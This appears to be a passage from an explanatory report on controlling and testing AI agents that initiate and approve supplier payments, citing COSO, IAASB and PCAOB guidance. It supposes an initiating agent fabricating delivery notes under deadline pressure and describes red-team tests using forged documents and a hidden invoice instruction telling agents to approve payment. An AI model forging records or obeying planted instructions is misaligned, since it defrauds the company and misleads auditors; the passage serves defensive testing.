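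The wording could also lead managers to tell the auditor too little. The IAASB requires managers to state in writing that they have disclosed any fraud they know of that involves managers, employees with important control duties, or others who could affect the accounts. A manager who thinks of the forged notes as a software fault could honestly sign this without mentioning them. The auditor can ask specifically about records that agents have made up. The auditor may also be able to report the problem without accusing anyone, because the PCAOB permits terms such as "irregularity" or "intentional misstatement" where "fraud" could cause confusion.

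Auditors may not discover a forgery until late in the audit. The SEC's 2022 staff statement *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* says they should keep considering fraud until they issue their report.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies its 2013 framework to AI that produces text, images or code, including agents. COSO released it on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). The guidance leaves ordinary segregation of duties in accounting software in place and adds controls for AI. The table sorts some of them by the purpose they would serve at the box manufacturer:

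| COSO's measure | Effect on errors | Effect on fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the AI's outputs as claims that need validation | Catches entries that conflict with the evidence | Blocks fraud only if the fraudster can't alter that evidence |
| Compare the outputs of independent models, or compare a model with conventional software | Catches mistakes that only one of them makes | Little, if both read the same forged document |
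| Separate the people who configure the AI from those who approve or review its outputs | Gives someone else a chance to notice a wrong setting | Blocks and deters fraud by administrators |
| Log prompts, outputs and model versions | Helps staff find the cause | Deters people who expect an investigator to trace them |

COSO lists malicious configuration changes as a source of fraud in automated transaction processing. It recommends locking the settings and requiring several people to approve a change. These controls also help with honest mistakes. In one of COSO's examples, a wrong currency-conversion setting delayed a company's month-end accounts by two days.

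Validation by several models mainly guards against errors, and less well than it sounds, because leading models tend to make the same mistakes. Confidence scores are also mainly useful against errors. In another of COSO's examples, an agent posts a reconciliation automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and the item breaks no policy. A person reviews everything else. This catches errors if the agent's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. But a forger makes the documents agree, so a fraudulent invoice may score higher than a genuine one that is smudged.

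COSO also suggests that companies may need to replace pass-or-fail tests of AI with acceptable ranges on several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage. A company might reasonably tolerate an error rate of 0.5%, but it should be more cautious about applying such a tolerance to fraud, because someone who discovers which invoices get through can submit only that kind.

How much evidence a company needs depends partly on whether it relies on the AI. Under COSO's working definition, managers rely on AI when its output is part of their evidence that a control over financial reporting works. For example, a manager who approves a posting after seeing only the AI's match is relying on it, but one who repeats the match on a sample is not. Letting an agent approve and release payments without human review would normally count as reliance, so the company should keep the agent's prompt, settings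 and model version, along with a record of how staff resolved exceptions.

Deloitte recommends matching the amount of human review and segregation of duties to the risk of each use, and agreeing early with auditors on what evidence they will accept. It also suggests monitoring how often people override the AI. If accounts staff override nearly all of the approving agent's objections, either the agent raises too many false alarms or the staff have stopped reading its objections.

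The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) welcomed the attention to controls. Its president, Anthony Pugliese, said that generative AI is advancing faster than most governance frameworks "were designed to handle" (Lamb, 2026, *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*).

### Measuring how many errors the approving agent misses

COSO's list of ways to check an AI system includes performance testing, in which a company runs the system on a set of test cases. To test an approving agent, the company can plant errors in invoices and count how many the agent accepts.

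The planted errors should be mistakes the initiating agent has made, and finding 59 of them at an error rate of 2% means checking about 2,950 past invoices. The company could also save errors that suppliers and warehouse staff report, but somebody has already noticed those, so they may be easier to catch.

The company then recreates each error in a new invoice with the usual supporting documents. It mixes these invoices with correct ones and sends them all to the approving agent in the normal way, using a test copy of the accounting system that cannot release money. The agent should have no sign that it is being tested.

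If the agent misses a share q of such errors, then

chance of catching all n planted errors = (1 − q)ⁿ

An agent with a miss rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching all 59 planted errors, and an agent with a higher miss rate has a smaller chance. Catching all 59 therefore supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. With 58 errors, the chance would be just over 5%, which is slightly too high to support the same claim.

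| Miss rate the company wants to rule out | Errors needed if the agent misses none | Errors needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 22 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

Before testing starts, the company has to choose how many errors the test will include and how many misses it will allow. If it kept running new tests of 59 errors until the agent caught them all, an agent with a 5% miss rate would have a 39% chance of passing within ten attempts.

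Few approvers are likely to pass. A human checker who misses 10% of errors, the rate Swain and Guttmann assumed, would catch all 59 only about once in 500 tests. For most companies, the test is more useful for estimating the miss rate. If the approving agent missed 15 of the 59, the estimate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 38%.

The calculation also assumes that each planted error is a separate test. Fifty-nine invoices with the same ambiguous date format mostly test whether the agent can read that format. Survey statisticians make a correction for groups of similar items:

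effective number of errors = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of errors in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. If the company plants 60 errors in 12 groups of five and r is 0.5, the 60 errors provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones. Catching all 60 would then rule out a miss rate above about 14%, compared with 5% if the errors were independent.

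A second set of errors, chosen at random by software, can help show why the agent misses things. Suppose it misses 20 of 100 random errors but 70 of 100 real ones. If the random errors are otherwise about as hard to spot, the formula that Yang and Park used for human dependence gives

b = (70 − 100 × 0.2) ÷ (100 × 0.8) = 62.5%

The two agents would then share the cause of well over half of the initiating agent's errors.

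The correct invoices in the test are used to measure how often the approver raises false alarms. If the approver accepts all of 59 correct invoices, the result supports a false-alarm rate below 5%. A rate near that limit could still delay up to 490 of the manufacturer's 9,800 correct invoices a year.

A good result applies only to the version tested. COSO notes that vendor updates and prompt changes can alter how an AI system performs. In its example of an expense-monitoring model, staff test a retrained version side by side with the old one before deploying it. The manufacturer could keep its planted errors and rerun them after each change to either agent. It should also add new ones, since an upgraded initiating agent may make different mistakes.

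### Testing with forged documents and improper instructions

In a fraud test, testers look for a way to get past both agents. COSO's examples of periodic evaluations that can find problems routine monitoring misses include simulated adversarial exercises, in which testers act like attackers.

For the box manufacturer, a tester could create a fictitious supplier and send a complete set of documents for boxes that never arrived. The forgeries should vary in quality. The IAASB lists signs that a document may be false, such as duplicated serial numbers or an electronic file last edited after its supposed completion date. A careful approving agent might notice these signs, but it cannot detect a flawless forgery by reading it. Flawless forgeries would therefore test whether the agent checks anything the forger did not supply, such as the warehouse's count.

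The company shouldn't expect its annual audit to find forged documents. The IAASB doesn't require auditors to perform procedures designed specifically to find them, but auditors must investigate any document that makes them suspicious.

The tester should also give the agents improper instructions, including ones that sound routine. A message from the purchasing manager might say the warehouse system is down and the delivery note will follow on Monday. An invoice might contain a hidden instruction for any agent that reads it to approve payment. In a third test, the initiating agent could answer every objection with a confident explanation but no new document.

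A rejected payment deters fraud much less if nobody reports it. The tester should therefore record whether the payment went through, whether a report reached a person with no part in the fraud, and whether that person acted on it.

The company should also test whether the initiating agent forges documents. It could withhold delivery notes, set a Friday deadline and count how often the agent fabricates a note. If the agent fabricates none in 59 varied tests, the earlier arithmetic supports a forgery rate below 5% under those conditions. The rate could differ with a stronger instruction or a larger reward.

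Some of the testing doesn't require forged invoices. The company can check its list of who can change each agent's prompt, settings and evidence to see whether any one person could mislead both agents. If anyone could, the company fails this test. The tester can then have an administrator raise the price tolerance in the test system and see whether a second person has to approve the change. An investigator who doesn't know who made the change should be able to identify the administrator from the logs alone.

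Someone outside the accounts department, such as the head of internal audit, should keep a list of the planted items and remove them afterwards, because a fake invoice left in the real ledger would itself be a misstatement.

### Looking for deterrence

Planted frauds show whether a control blocks an attempt, but deterrence happens before anyone tries. To test for deterrence in an agent, the company can repeat the missing-note test with two versions of the prompt. In one, it tells the initiating agent that the approving agent will compare each delivery note with the warehouse count. In the other, it doesn't mention the check. If the initiating agent forges fewer notes when it expects the comparison, the warning has changed its behaviour.

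The company would need about 120 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in forgeries from 30% to 15%. Even a clear fall could come from the reminder that delivery notes matter rather than from mentioning the check. A third version could test this by mentioning the notes' importance but not the check.

The company can ask employees in an anonymous survey whether they think a false invoice would be discovered and traced. Deterrence depends on what employees believe, even if they are wrong.

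### Why passing one test says little about the other

Suppose an approving agent catches all 59 planted errors because each entry conflicts with the invoice, purchase order or delivery note. Someone then submits a false invoice with a forged purchase order and delivery note. The three documents agree, so the agent makes the same comparison and approves the invoice.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose the company replaces the approving agent with a program that releases payment only if the warehouse has entered a matching count. The program would stop every invoice for boxes that never arrived, unless someone in the warehouse helped by entering a false count. But if the count matched, it would pass an invoice with the wrong tax or in the wrong expense account.

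The results also need different arithmetic. An average miss rate describes honest errors well, but a thief can aim for the weakest point. Suppose a tester tries five kinds of fraud, 12 times each:

| Planted fraud | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|
| Supplier that doesn't exist | 12 of 12 |
| Changed bank details | 12 of 12 |
| Hidden instructions in an invoice | 12 of 12 |
| Raised price tolerance | 12 of 12 |
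| False claim that boxes went straight to a customer | 0 of 12 |

The controls blocked 80% of the attempts, but a purchasing manager who knows about the last weakness could succeed nearly every time. For fraud, the company should report the worst result as well as the average, and fix that weakness first. Even if the controls blocked all five methods every time, there could be a sixth that the tester didn't think of.

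This difference remains even when automation improves. The IAASB notes that automated processes may reduce accidental errors but do not overcome the risk that managers will override them. The PCAOB expects auditors to examine individual journal entries even when the controls over them seem to work. A manufacturer whose agents make fewer mistakes each year could still be defrauded into paying for boxes that never arrived.
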